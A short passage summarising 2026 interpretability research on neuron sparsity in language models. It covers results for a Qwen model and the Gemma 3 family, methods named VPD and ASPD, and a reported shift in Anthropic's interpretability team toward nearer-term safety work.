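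*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. In a Qwen model that uses only some of its MLP units for each token, keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 selected neurons in each layer and setting the others to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models with the same limit on the increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed at each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be sparser, but researchers would still have far more neurons to explain.

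These studies use evidence from running the model to support treating neurons as units of analysis, and VPD and ASPD need the same kind of evidence to find their replacement units. A complete account of a model in terms of either neurons or these replacements is still a long way off. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift by Anthropic's interpretability team from fully explaining a model's mechanisms towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.
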